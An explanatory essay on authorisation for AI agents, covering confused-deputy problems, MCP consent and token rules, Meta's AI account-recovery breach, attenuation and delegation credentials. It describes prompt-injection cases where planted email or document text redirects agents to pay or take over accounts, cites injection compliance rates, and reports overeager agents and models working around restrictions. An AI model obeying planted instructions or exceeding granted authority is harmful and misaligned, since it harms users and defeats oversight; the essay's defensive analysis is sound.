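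The Stripe toolkit's two controls are a list of allowed actions and the restrictions on the agent's key. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on the amount, currency, customer and other details that the model supplies. An agent allowed to issue refunds can therefore attempt any refund the key permits.

Mellafe Zuvic also tested the default behaviour with a scripted tool call in place of a live model. The call would change a merchant's payout account to one the merchant had not approved. LangChain carried it out against a simulated payments service, and a companion test found the same gap in LlamaIndex. ScopeGate, a control from the same paper, refused the identical call. The script makes the test repeatable, but the test measures only what the framework does with a bad call, not how often a model would write one.

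The audit's only author also designed the proposed remedy. The audit covers only public code, and Stripe's servers may perform further checks that outsiders can't inspect. It doesn't report a vulnerability in any of the products, because the frameworks leave it to developers to add their own checks. The finding is about defaults, and it matters for agents whose developers have given them tools with real effects without adding any check of the tools' arguments. The audit doesn't estimate how many such agents there are.

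*Delegation Without Trust* independently reached the same conclusion about LangGraph by running it with a scripted agent. It also inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and found no built-in authorisation in either. Its authors sell a product in this field, so they have an interest in the result, but the paper acknowledges that none of these frameworks claims to be an authorisation system. It rates the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules as partial protection. A server that follows the rules accepts only tokens issued for that server, so a token can't be reused on a different one. But the rules don't require an agent that delegates work to pass on less authority than it has.

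Systems often don't even check who is making a request. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues, who found that over 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without any authentication.

### The argument against relying on the requester

The case against requester-based review has four steps:

1. Requester-based review gives the same verdict for every party that acts through the same requester.
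2. Some trusted requesters take direction from parties with less authority.
3. The review has no information about that direction.
4. A party can therefore obtain an action that nobody granted it.

Everyone behind one requester gets the same verdict by definition, because a function returns the same output for the same inputs. One objection is that designers can make the requester's identity more precise, as Abadi and colleagues proposed for an operating system. They observed that conventional systems treat every program in a user's session as fully trusted by the user, although a user who lets a word processor open documents may not want it to open financial records. In their design, a principal's name therefore records how the user logged in and which programs led to the request. An access list could then admit a user called Ted only when he logged in remotely and the program making the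 request was Microsoft Word.

With names like these, the payments service could distinguish "the assistant, started by Ana" from "the assistant, started by her colleague". But programs marked as services run under their own names no matter who called them. An assistant that runs all day for the whole office would naturally be a service, so its name would include neither Ana nor her colleague. The names record only who started which program. The supplier's email doesn't start a program, so it would not appear in the name even if the office ran a separate assistant for each person. More precise names let the payments service treat some parties differently, but it must still treat requests the same way if they differ only in parties that the name leaves out. Abadi and colleagues add that the rules have to stay simple enough for the people responsible for them to understand, which limits how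 much detail a name can usefully contain.

The claim that trusted requesters take direction from less trusted parties is easiest to dispute for prompt injection, because developers might train models to ignore instructions from the wrong source. Surapani and colleagues accept that such training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a test that measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised action after reading planted instructions. On average, the 12 cheaper models did so 60% of the time and the 15 flagship models 19%. One flagship, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never did.

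These figures count attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts, and they come from one author's collection of short scenarios. Both groups also contained models with high rates, so choosing an expensive model does not guarantee a low one. The presentation of the request can make a large difference. In a separate comparison, GLM-4.7 complied 28% of the time when the planted request was crude and every time when it appeared to be part of the user's task. If a model never complied with one set of attacks, that is therefore weak evidence about how it would respond to better ones. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a 2026 paper by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian which argues that agents may always remain susceptible.

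Better training would address only part of the problem, because many requesters are meant to take direction from less trusted parties. The office set up its assistant to take requests from people like Ana, and paying invoices involves acting on what suppliers write. Even a model immune to prompt injection would still have to do both.

*The confused deputy problem*, by the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a similar case that doesn't involve AI. AWS's CloudTrail service records activity in a customer's account and can deliver the logs to storage in a different account if the storage's owner allows CloudTrail to write there. This permission covers the CloudTrail service, regardless of which customer configured it. Unless the owner adds a condition that checks on whose behalf CloudTrail is acting, a stranger may be able to use CloudTrail to deliver their own logs to the same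 storage.

AWS's remedy is also the best objection to the claim that the review has no information about who is directing the requester. AWS services now include the account they are acting for in their requests, and the storage owner can add a condition that accepts only requests made for the expected account. AWS recommends a similar method for outside companies that work in many customers' accounts. The company gives each customer a unique identifier and includes it in every request it makes for that customer, and the customer's access policy accepts only that identifier. The company has to control the identifiers, or one customer might be able to use another's.

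Methods like these can fix the problem when some trustworthy component knows which party it is working for. They also suggest that *ACLs Don't* goes too far if it is read as saying that no access list can decide correctly when three parties are involved. AWS's services add the missing information to the request. The office could do the same for Ana by having the host attach her name to every payment request, because the host is ordinary software and knows who is logged in.

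The supplier is harder to identify. If a colleague asks the assistant to process the day's invoices and a sentence in an email leads to a payment, the host will attach the colleague's name to it, which is accurate but incomplete. In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), the engineer Nik Kale describes an agent that a user has asked to summarise a document. Hidden text in the document leads the agent to change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset. Every credential is valid and the record of delegation is intact, but the user asked for neither action. The record names the people who gave the agent its authority, but not the document's author.

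The conclusion that a party can obtain an action nobody granted it rests on two further assumptions, that the review allows the requester to perform the action for somebody and that nothing else prevents it. The first would fail if the office refused every payment the assistant requested, but the office would then also refuse the colleague's legitimate payments. The second would fail if the assistant turned Ana down, but her lack of access would then depend on the model's behaviour and not on the review.

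The words "nobody granted it" may not apply to every office. When an office gives the assistant permission to pay, it may accept that anyone who can reach the assistant might cause a payment. This is sometimes reasonable, as with reminders about the electricity bill. But an office that wants only certain colleagues to approve payments needs a review that treats Ana's requests differently from theirs, and a review can't do that if it receives the same inputs in both cases.

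### The same action from an owner and a stranger

A review sometimes has to consider who is asking as well as the action. For example, a request to change the email address on a customer's account is routine if it comes from the account's owner, but from a stranger it may be the first step in taking over the account, because many services send password resets to that address. The tool, the account and the new address could be the same in both cases, so a review based on the action alone would have to refuse both requests or allow both.

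Anthropic encountered a version of this problem when it built the automatic mode for Claude Code. Of the versions the developers compared, the one that showed the reviewing model only the agent's tool calls let through the smallest share of dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. They therefore let the reviewing model read the user's messages too. Anthropic doesn't give figures for this comparison, but the result is unsurprising, since a tool call rarely shows whether anyone wanted it.

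In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Deleting the job would be fine if it belonged to the user and was the one they meant, but it could have belonged to someone else. The automatic mode would block the deletion because the agent had inferred which job to delete.

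Some actions get the same answer no matter who requests them. An organisation might let anyone look up public documentation, which Surapani and colleagues give as an example of a low-risk action, and forbid everyone from sending personal data outside the organisation without explicit approval. A check against a list of approved accounts still depends on who is asking, because whoever wrote the list has already decided whose accounts belong on it. In Mellafe Zuvic's test, the list contained one account, the merchant's own. A company that handled payouts for thousands of merchants would need a separate list for each one, and reviewing a request would require knowing which merchant it was for.

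Before the company's support agent changes an account's email address, the review has to establish that the originator, the person in the conversation, owns the target account. Checking that the request came from the support agent doesn't help, because the same agent makes the call for the owner and for a stranger. The review needs an action-based check to identify which account the call would change, and reliable information about the originator to determine whether the change is allowed.

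### Whether an indirect route needs intent

The stranger in that example wants to take over the account, but an agent can also exceed someone's permissions when nobody wants it to. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeagerness: the agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happens to find.
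- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges the effects, for example by treating a shared resource as one set aside for testing.
- Prompt injection: planted instructions redirect the agent to an attacker's task.
- Misalignment: the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it tests every model it releases for it.

Suppose Ana asks the office assistant to sort out the overdue invoices, by which she means list them. The assistant might pay them all because it is overeager, or because it mistakenly believes it is connected to a test version of the payments service. It might also be following instructions in a supplier's email, or pursuing some purpose of its own. The payments service could receive the same call in all four cases.

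If the assistant is overeager or mistaken, Ana is still the originator in the sense that her request led to the payment, although she didn't want a payment and isn't allowed to make one. The payment took an indirect route without any bad intent, because it went through a component with a permission she lacks and the service had no information about her. Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy doesn't include motive either.

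If a colleague who is allowed to approve payments had made the same vague request, the assistant would have done something the colleague didn't ask for, but the colleague would have gained no new access. This is a failure to follow instructions, not an indirect route. The office would still want to prevent it, and the same check on the action might do so.

Anthropic's defence is to block the action whichever of the four causes produced it. Mellafe Zuvic takes the same view of a model secretly trained to misbehave, because its unauthorised call is indistinguishable at the check from one caused by prompt injection. This helps considerably in practice, because it may be hard to establish afterwards why a model did something. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases working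 around a restriction instead of stopping.

A review therefore has to consider what the user intended, though it can ignore the agent's motives. Anthropic's reviewing model checks whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the user's goal. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The reviewing model reads the user's messages but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might persuade it that a harmful action was safe or that the user had already approved it.

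Motives matter more when an organisation decides how far to trust a check. An overeager or mistaken agent isn't looking for weaknesses in the review, so its past errors are a reasonable guide to its future ones. Anthropic could tune its reviewing model to real examples of overeagerness and mistakes from its own testing. An attacker can keep changing the wording until something works, as the results for GLM-4.7 suggest, so a check that has caught every accident may still miss a deliberate attempt.

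The cause also affects what else needs fixing after the action is blocked. If the assistant mistook the real payments service for a test version, the office could label the two more clearly. If an email misled it, the office would need to find the email and look for any other actions it led to. If the assistant had a goal of its own, neither fix would help much, and the office would probably have to stop using it for payments.

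## Tools that act with their own authority

In the accounts office so far, the payments service has offered its tools directly to the assistant. Often, though, the MCP server is a separate program that turns the assistant's calls into requests to another company's service. Both the connection from the assistant to the tool and the connection from the tool to the service then need protection. The tool needs a credential for the second connection. If that credential is the tool's own, the service will treat the tool as the requester no matter who asked the assistant to act, which makes the tool a deputy like Hardy's compiler.

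The Model Context Protocol's (MCP) authorisation rules mostly cover the connection between client and server. Its *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional and sets rules for servers that clients reach over the web. Servers on the user's own machine should instead take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) describes one setup in which a developer puts an API key, a common kind of credential, into those settings, and the server uses it to connect to the services behind it. The MCP specification does not cover how the server should authenticate itself to those services.

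peteski22 (2025), in *MCP's Identity Crisis*, argues that developers who settle for one fixed credential per server are responding rationally to their constraints. They have no standard way to pass a user's identity on to the service behind the server, the security guidance forbids them to forward the user's token, and the alternative means building OAuth into every server. One developer's blog can't establish how common the practice is, but it does explain why careful people might end up with it.

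### Three credentials for one payment

Suppose Ana asks the assistant to pay an invoice and the host allows the call. The outcome then depends on the credential the tool presents to the payments service.

With a shared service account, the payment succeeds and the log attributes it to the tool. The office can prevent this only if the host or the tool checks whether Ana is allowed to pay. The advantages of a shared account are that it works when nobody is logged in, for instance when the assistant pays the electricity bill overnight, and that the office has only one key to look after.

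The tool could instead present a token that the payments service issued to the user. Ana has no access to the service, so she has no token and her payment fails. A colleague's payment succeeds under the colleague's own name. If the service limits that colleague to €1,000, the limit now also applies to payments made through the assistant. But the tool can do anything the token allows, whether or not the colleague asked for it. If a supplier's email misleads the assistant into making a payment, that payment will use the colleague's permissions instead of the assistant's. An attacker who broke into the tool would also get every user's token stored there.

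The narrowest option is a token for one tool and one purpose, such as letting the payments tool pay €400, once, to the account on file for a particular invoice. The issuer first checks that the person asking may make such a payment, so Ana can't get one. If the supplier's email later leads the assistant to use a different account number, the call won't match the token. This is close to the single-payment capability that would have left the email little to influence.

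However, if the assistant fills in the token's details after reading the email, the colleague may approve a token for the wrong account. People also tend to run out of attention when they have to approve every payment separately. A token for "today's invoices" would avoid most of those approvals, but the email could then influence more of the payment details.

| Credential the tool presents | Ana asks for a payment | An email alters a payment that a colleague wanted |
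|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | succeeds | succeeds |
| User's own token | fails | succeeds, within the colleague's limits |
| Token for one tool and one payment | fails | fails if the token's details came from a reliable source |

These outcomes assume that neither the host nor the tool adds its own check. The office could also combine the designs, using a shared account to read invoices and single-payment tokens to pay them.

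Users who can't log in have no valid token to present, so a tool that helps them recover their accounts has to act with the company's authority.

### Meta's account-support assistant

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it was rolling out an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram. Besides answering questions, the assistant could take actions such as resetting passwords and updating profile settings, at first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta's *Customer support* page also lists changing contact information and helping users regain access to their accounts. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in to either app, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

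Such an assistant is a deputy by design, so its safety depends on checking that the person asking owns the account. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that users of Instagram's AI-assisted recovery tool could ask for a password reset link by email. The system should have rejected any address that didn't match the one on the account, but a bug caused it to send the link anyway. A stranger could then reset the password, and could log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

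Comparing two email addresses is an action-based check. It doesn't reveal who is typing, but it works because the link can go only to a mailbox that the owner probably controls. A stranger can ask for a link but won't receive it. An owner who has lost access to that mailbox also fails the check and needs another way to prove ownership.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. They list 20,225 people affected, which is better read as an upper bound. In its letter about the 37 users in Nebraska, Meta explains that it counted people whose passwords were reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. The real owners may have made some of those resets. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* applies the same caveat to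 the national total. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* instead treats the figure as a lower bound, reporting "at least 20,225".

Meta writes that it disabled the tool on the day it identified the problem and cancelled all the reset links that had come from the faulty path. It made the owners of potentially affected accounts authenticate themselves before regaining access and told them to choose new passwords. Meta had not yet fixed the email check, but it promised to do so before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

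News reports disagree with the letter on some points. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that Meta disabled the vulnerable functions on 29 May, two days before the discovery date in the official notices, and that the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication. But Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the hackers who publicised the method said it failed against any account with a second factor, which supports Meta's version.

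### Whether the attack needed prompt injection

Commentators classified the incident differently. Aiden Sinnott, a researcher at the security firm Sophos, considered it a form of prompt injection, in the broad sense of manipulating a chatbot into malicious actions, according to the AI company Arthur. The Decoder calls it both a prompt injection and a confused deputy. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, thought it hardly qualified as prompt injection and blamed Meta for giving a support bot access that made account takeovers possible.

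Willison seems to be right if the term covers only instructions planted in material that an agent reads. The strangers typed their requests into a chat window that Meta had built to receive requests, and they asked for something the tool existed to provide. The software behind an ordinary web form, with boxes for the account name and email address, would have sent the same link if it had lacked the same check, and there would have been no language model to manipulate.

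The tool was a confused deputy in Karp's sense, because it used its permissions on an account that somebody else had named. The case fits the formal condition from Siu and colleagues less well, because nobody had confirmed who the user was.

Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate code path. The company has an obvious interest in blaming an ordinary bug instead of its AI product, and outsiders can't inspect the code. But whatever the model wrote, the software that sent the link could have blocked it.

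Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, is much less optimistic about repairs. He expects Meta has blocked this tactic but thinks there are many others that nobody can block as a class, because chatbots based on language models are "not trustworthy enough for this application". Krebs quotes Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, who points out that callers can also trick human support staff into giving them access to someone else's account.

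Both of them have a strong case wherever the model makes the decision. If the model judges whether someone sounds like the owner, a more convincing story may always succeed. But if ordinary software sends reset links only to the address on file, no story can redirect them. Schneier's objection therefore applies mainly to exceptions, such as owners who have lost access to their mailbox, because someone or something has to weigh their evidence. Meta could leave those cases to people, though people make mistakes there too, as Goldin's comparison illustrates.

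### Consent that carries over to another client

The MCP security guidance uses the term "confused deputy" for a more specific fault, in which a user's consent to one client also gives another client access. The fault affects proxy servers, which connect many MCP clients to a single outside service.

In OAuth, an authorisation server asks users for consent and issues tokens. It identifies each application by a client ID. After a user consents, it may store a cookie in the user's browser so that it needn't ask about the same client ID again. Some outside services can't register new clients automatically, so an MCP proxy often uses one fixed ID at the outside service for all its clients.

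Suppose Ana's colleague connects the office assistant to an outside bookkeeping service through such a proxy and agrees on the consent screen. If a different client later requests access through the same proxy, the service's authorisation server receives the same ID, finds the cookie and skips the screen, even though the colleague never approved this client. If the client belongs to an attacker, the attacker may be able to use the bookkeeping service as the colleague.

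The outside service checked only for consent to the proxy, because the proxy was the only client it could identify.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* puts the missing check in the proxy, which can tell its clients apart. The proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before contacting the outside service. If a client isn't on the list, the proxy must show its own consent page with the client's name, the access requested and the address that will receive the tokens. If the proxy uses a cookie to remember the user's answer, the cookie must apply only to that client. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, which accompany the July 2026 revision, keep the central requirement that a proxy with a fixed ID obtain consent for each client that registers itself automatically.

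AuthZed, which sells authorisation software, reports that researchers have found the fault in at least one real product. It says Obsidian Security disclosed a way to bypass consent on the MCP server of Square, a payments company. The flaw also involved a shared fixed client ID and could have given access to merchants' profiles and private transaction histories.

A consent page is useful only if it names the right client. The protocol's newer method of identifying clients can't by itself stop a program on the user's machine from posing as another local client. The July guidance recommends extra warnings in that situation and requires authorisation servers to show the host name of the address where they will send the user back.

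### Tokens meant for another recipient

The other fault is token passthrough. An MCP server receives a token from a client and forwards it to the service behind the server, without checking that the server is the token's intended recipient (its "audience" in OAuth).

A server that forwards the user's own token to the service behind it creates several security risks. The service's log may show a request as coming from somewhere other than the server that sent it, which makes incidents harder to investigate. Limits that the service applies according to a token's audience may stop working. A thief with a stolen token can use a server that doesn't check tokens before forwarding them as a relay. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can get into the rest.

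Under the current rules, a client must name the server it wants a token for, both when it asks for authorisation and when it collects the token. The server must verify that the token was issued for it and reject any other. It must not forward the client's token. When it acts as an OAuth client of another service, it uses a separate token from that service's authorisation server. So if the assistant presents a token for the office's invoice archive to the payments server, the payments server must refuse it, even if the token is genuine and belongs to someone who may approve payments.

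A practical weakness is that an authorisation server can write the recipient into a token only if it supports this kind of binding. Clients must name the recipient whether or not the authorisation server supports it. An MCP server that receives a token without a named recipient must verify in some other way that the token was meant for it, or reject the token.

The rules also don't require the separate token to be the user's. An MCP server can check Ana's token correctly on the first connection and then use its own standing key on the second, so the payments service can again identify only the tool. The MCP server is then the last component that can check whether Ana may make this payment.

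### What the July 2026 revision changed

Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the release candidate in May and called the revision the largest since the protocol's launch. The revision took effect on 28 July. That day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits above 400 million. Most of the work went into removing sessions, so that any copy of a server can handle any request. The list of changes published by Model Context Protocol (2026) does not include recipient-bound tokens, and Gupta notes in *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* that these have been mandatory since mid-2025.

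Several of the authorisation changes deal with clients that use many authorisation servers. An attacker who runs one of those servers may try to get the client to send it a code or token that an honest server issued. If a response names its issuer, the client must now check that this is the issuer it expected before it exchanges the code for a token. It must also store its credentials separately for each issuer and never reuse them with another. In effect, the credentials that clients use to obtain tokens now have an intended recipient too.

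The revision also discourages automatic client registration, which is one of the conditions for the consent fault. Clients should instead publish a description of themselves at a web address, which serves as their ID. Automatic registration works with older authorisation servers, so proxies that allow it still need separate consent for each client.

Another change allows a server to ask the user a question, such as whether to delete some files, only while it is handling a request from the client. According to the announcement, every such question will trace back to something that users "(or their agent)" started. The words in brackets also cover an agent that is following instructions in a supplier's email.

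The revision is less helpful to anyone who wants tokens for a single purpose. If a client lacks a scope that a call needs, it can request a new token, and the specification recommends including all its earlier scopes along with the missing one. This saves the user from approving the same permissions repeatedly, but a client that needed permission to pay on Monday will probably still have it on Friday, when the colleague only wants it to read invoices.

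### A valid token and an unwanted payment

Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* considers the authorisation changes worthwhile but notes that they improve how a client authenticates to a server, and that the specification still doesn't cover authorisation of individual requests. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* likewise argues that OAuth is a framework for delegating access, and that something else has to decide whether each action should go ahead. Both come from companies that sell products in this area, but the accounts office example supports their point.

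If a supplier's email misleads the assistant while it is processing the colleague's invoices, the payments server can follow every rule about consent and token recipients and still pay the wrong account. The token is valid, names the payments server as its recipient and covers payments. The colleague agreed, perhaps weeks ago, that this client could make payments, but has never seen this payment. A token that recorded a chain of delegation would also name the agents in between, but it still wouldn't show that the colleague wanted to pay that account.

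Better tokens would not have fixed Meta's tool either. Its users were locked out, so they had no valid login for the tool to pass on. A perfect credential for the tool itself would have shown only that the request came from Meta's real support system.

The specification does let a server consider the action itself, because the server may decide which scopes a call needs based on the call's arguments and context. The payments server could require an extra scope for any payment to a new account, so the colleague would have to approve the first such payment. But if that scope covers new accounts in general, the client will keep it after that approval, and the next payment to an unfamiliar account will go through without the colleague being asked. To prevent this, the server would need a scope limited to the particular account, or a separate check on every payment.

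## Delegation to subagents

A separate check on every payment must compare the payment with something, such as the colleague's request. This comparison is harder when the agent that makes the call has had no contact with the colleague. In the accounts office, the assistant can pass payment work to the finance subagent, which receives only the information the assistant passes on. Suppose the subagent also has its own credential for the payments service.

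### How limits get lost

Surapani and colleagues use the term authority drift for cases where the permission behind a request becomes broader, harder to attribute or longer-lasting than what the user granted by the time the request reaches a tool. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which only requires reading. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the subagent makes the payment with a valid credential.

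Part of the problem is that the agent summarises the task, and a summary always leaves something out. Limits are easy to leave out because people often don't state them. If Ana asks for a list of overdue invoices, she is unlikely to add "and don't pay them", since she can't pay invoices anyway. That limit is in the office's access lists, so even a word-for-word copy of her message would not pass it on.

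If the assistant tells the subagent not to pay anything, the subagent's language model might not follow that instruction. The payments service can't enforce it either, because it receives the subagent's credential but not the instruction, and it applies the subagent's permissions.

An agent's permissions can also widen over time. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token may still be valid after the task is finished, and that a call appropriate as the first step of a task may be inappropriate as the fiftieth.

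### Attenuation as a rule on sets

The usual remedy is attenuation, the rule that delegated authority may shrink at each handover but never grow. It is easiest to state with sets. Let S₀ be the set of actions the user may cause, S₁ the set the assistant may perform for this task, and S₂ the set the subagent may perform for it. The rule is

S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀.

However many agents are in the chain, each agent's set of permitted actions must lie inside the set of the agent before it. The last agent can therefore do only what the user was entitled to cause.

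Suppose Ana asks for a list of overdue invoices, the assistant gives the job to the finance subagent, and the subagent then tries to pay one of them.

| | Rule kept | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | read any invoice | read any invoice |
| The assistant, for this task | read any invoice | read any invoice |
| The finance subagent | read overdue invoices | read or pay any invoice |
| The attempted payment | refused | succeeds |

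If the office follows the rule, the subagent gets a credential that only lets it read overdue invoices, so the payments service refuses the payment. Otherwise, the subagent uses its standing credential and can make the payment, which neither Ana nor the assistant could do for this task.

The words "for this task" are essential because the assistant's standing permissions include paying. If the office compared the subagent's permissions with those, it would conclude that the handover was fine because both may pay, and Ana would get a payment she isn't allowed to make. The office therefore has to work out the permission sets again for each task, starting from the person who asked, which requires the host to record who that person was.

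The rule doesn't determine how much each set should shrink. If a colleague may approve payments up to €1,000, the rule allows the assistant to pass on all of that authority or, more safely, only a token for a single payment.

A set of permitted actions also doesn't limit how often an agent performs them. Suppose the colleague's limit were €1,000 a day and the assistant started three subagents, each with permission to pay up to €1,000. Each handover would follow the rule, yet together the subagents could pay €3,000. To prevent this, the payments service would need to keep a running total of payments made on the colleague's behalf. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar problem with information. An assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts can infer relationships that no single source discloses. They consider limiting such combinations one of the main unsolved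 problems in the field.

### Android apps that lent out their permissions

The same problem arose on smartphones well before AI agents. On Android in 2011, users approved each app's permissions, such as using the camera or sending text messages, when they installed it. Apps could also send each other messages. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when an app with a permission performs a privileged action for an app without it. They describe this as a special case of the confused deputy, in which the deputy's authority comes from the user's approval.

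They sampled 872 apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it had permissions and a component that could run in the background and accept messages from any other app. By this definition, 320 apps (37%) were at risk, including 11 of the 16 core apps.

An app at risk isn't necessarily vulnerable, because it might do nothing sensitive when a message arrives, or it might check the sender's permissions while it runs. But Felt and colleagues examined 50 randomly selected apps with public components and found only one that used such checks to protect a component of this kind.

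They then searched the at-risk core apps for paths from an outside message to a protected function, and confirmed 15 vulnerabilities in five of the apps. For instance, the buttons in the phone's Settings app sent it a message to turn wifi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off, but the app didn't check that the message came from those buttons. The Android team confirmed and fixed several of the vulnerabilities.

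The true number was probably higher, since the search tool couldn't follow some kinds of path. Later work suggests that results depend heavily on the tool. When Demissie, Ceccato and Shar tested their own method on 595 open-source apps, it detected 30 vulnerable ones. Of the two existing tools they compared it with, one detected a single app from that group and the other detected none.

Felt and colleagues didn't want to rely on app developers to solve the problem. Most developers aren't security experts, and a developer whose app lends out its permissions isn't harmed by it. The same is probably true of many people who publish subagents.

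Their defence, IPC Inspection, therefore works inside the operating system. (IPC is inter-process communication, here the messages between apps.) Whenever a requesting app R sends a message to a deputy D, the system reduces the deputy's permissions to those that both apps have:

P(D) becomes P(D) ∩ P(R).

The deputy's resulting permissions never exceed the requester's, so attenuation holds without any effort from the deputy's developer. If the deputy then sends a message to another app, that app keeps only the permissions all three share. Because the user might be using an app when a message arrives, the system normally starts a separate copy to handle the message and leaves the user's copy unchanged. An Android prototype stopped every attack the researchers had found.

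In the office, Ana and the assistant share only the permission to read invoices, so that is all the assistant could do for her. The finance subagent could do no more than that, even if its own credential allowed more.

The defence doesn't cover replies. When a deputy answers, the system leaves the requester's permissions unchanged, because reducing them would stop many apps from working. Felt and colleagues recognised that a malicious reply could mislead the requester, but considered this uncommon. It is a bigger concern with language models, because an assistant reads whatever text comes back and may treat it as an instruction, whereas an app that asks for a barcode expects a barcode. If the finance subagent quotes the supplier's email in its report, the assistant reads the supplier's words while it still has all its permissions for the task.

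### When a deputy should do more than its caller

Reducing a deputy to its caller's permissions works badly when the deputy exists to do what its caller can't. ZXing, a popular barcode scanner, used the phone's camera for other apps after asking the user. Beer Cloud, an app for finding bars that serve a particular beer, relied on ZXing to identify the beer and had no camera permission of its own. Under IPC Inspection, ZXing would lose access to the camera whenever Beer Cloud called it.

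Beer Cloud's developer could fix this by requesting the camera permission, although the app would never use the camera directly. This would make security slightly worse, because ZXing already asked the user and one more app would have access to the camera. Another app, ScrobbleDroid, would need four extra permissions to keep working with Android's music player, even though the part of the player it used didn't need all four.

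Such cases were common. In a random sample of 20 apps, Felt and colleagues found 11 that deliberately offered functions to other apps, used such functions, or both. The defence might have required small changes from their developers. Four apps in the sample exposed functions by accident, and the defence would have helped them without any drawback.

Felt and colleagues suggested that the phone could prompt the user to grant the caller a missing permission temporarily, but they didn't build it. This approach would avoid permanent grants, though users would have to click through more approval requests.

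The office has a deputy of this kind if it wants the assistant to pay the electricity bill whenever anyone forwards a reminder. A strict intersection would block the payment when Ana forwards the reminder. Giving her a general payment permission would allow it, but would also remove the limit the office cares about. It would be better for someone who may approve payments to set up one exception, with the payee and a maximum amount fixed in advance. Ana could then cause only that one additional action, and every later handover could still follow the rule. But someone has to think of each exception before it is needed, which is a drawback when people value the assistant for its flexibility.

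### Carrying the chain in a credential

The payments service can apply the rule only if it has reliable information about whom the subagent is acting for and what limits it must act within. A credential can carry some of this information.

One way is OAuth token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *RFC 8693*, a 2020 internet standard. A program sends a token to an authorisation server and receives a different one, for example to use with another service. The request contains a subject token, which represents the party on whose behalf the program is asking. It may also contain an actor token, which represents the party that will act.

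The standard calls this delegation if the new token names both parties, which lets the payments service see that the finance subagent is acting for the colleague. If the token names only the colleague, the standard calls it impersonation, and the service can't distinguish the two. If the token names Ana as the subject, the service could refuse the payment even though the subagent is allowed to pay.

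A token can also record a longer chain by nesting earlier actors inside the current one. After the colleague's request has passed through the assistant to the subagent, the token would name the colleague as the subject, the subagent as the current actor and the assistant as an earlier actor. This record is useful for investigating a payment afterwards, but under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only" and services must not consider them in access decisions. So the payments service can't use them to refuse requests that have passed through an agent that reads email from outside the company.

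Token exchange also allows attenuation without requiring it. A program may request a narrower scope, and Jones and colleagues suggest restricting scope to reduce abuse, but the authorisation server determines what it issues. The old and new tokens aren't closely linked, so if the office cancels the colleague's original token, the subagent's may keep working unless the office's system passes the cancellation along.

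Systems also implement the chain differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal from April, notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token. Many systems infer the actor from the OAuth client ID, which fails when several agents share one ID. The draft proposes a common format and recommends that services check the subject and the current actor together for sensitive requests. It deliberately does not specify who may act for whom, so the office would still have to decide whether the finance subagent may make payments for Ana.

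Macaroons (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) enforce narrowing more directly. They are credentials to which any holder can add conditions, called caveats. A service honours a request only if it meets every caveat, so adding one can never expand what the credential allows.

The design relies on HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. The payments service starts with a secret key K and an identifier, and computes a signature. Each new caveat then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

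s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, first caveat)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, second caveat)

A holder receives the identifier, the list of caveats and only the latest signature. Suppose the host adds a caveat that limits the macaroon to one invoice, and the assistant adds one that makes it expire in ten minutes before giving it to the finance subagent. The subagent has s₂, but to remove the time limit it would need s₁, which it has never had and can't calculate from s₂. It can still add a third caveat, because that takes only s₂. The service has K, so it can recompute the sequence and detect any change.

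The assistant can create the narrower credential without contacting an authorisation server, which token exchange would require. A caveat can also require proof from another service, so the office could add a caveat that requires fresh confirmation from a colleague before any large payment.

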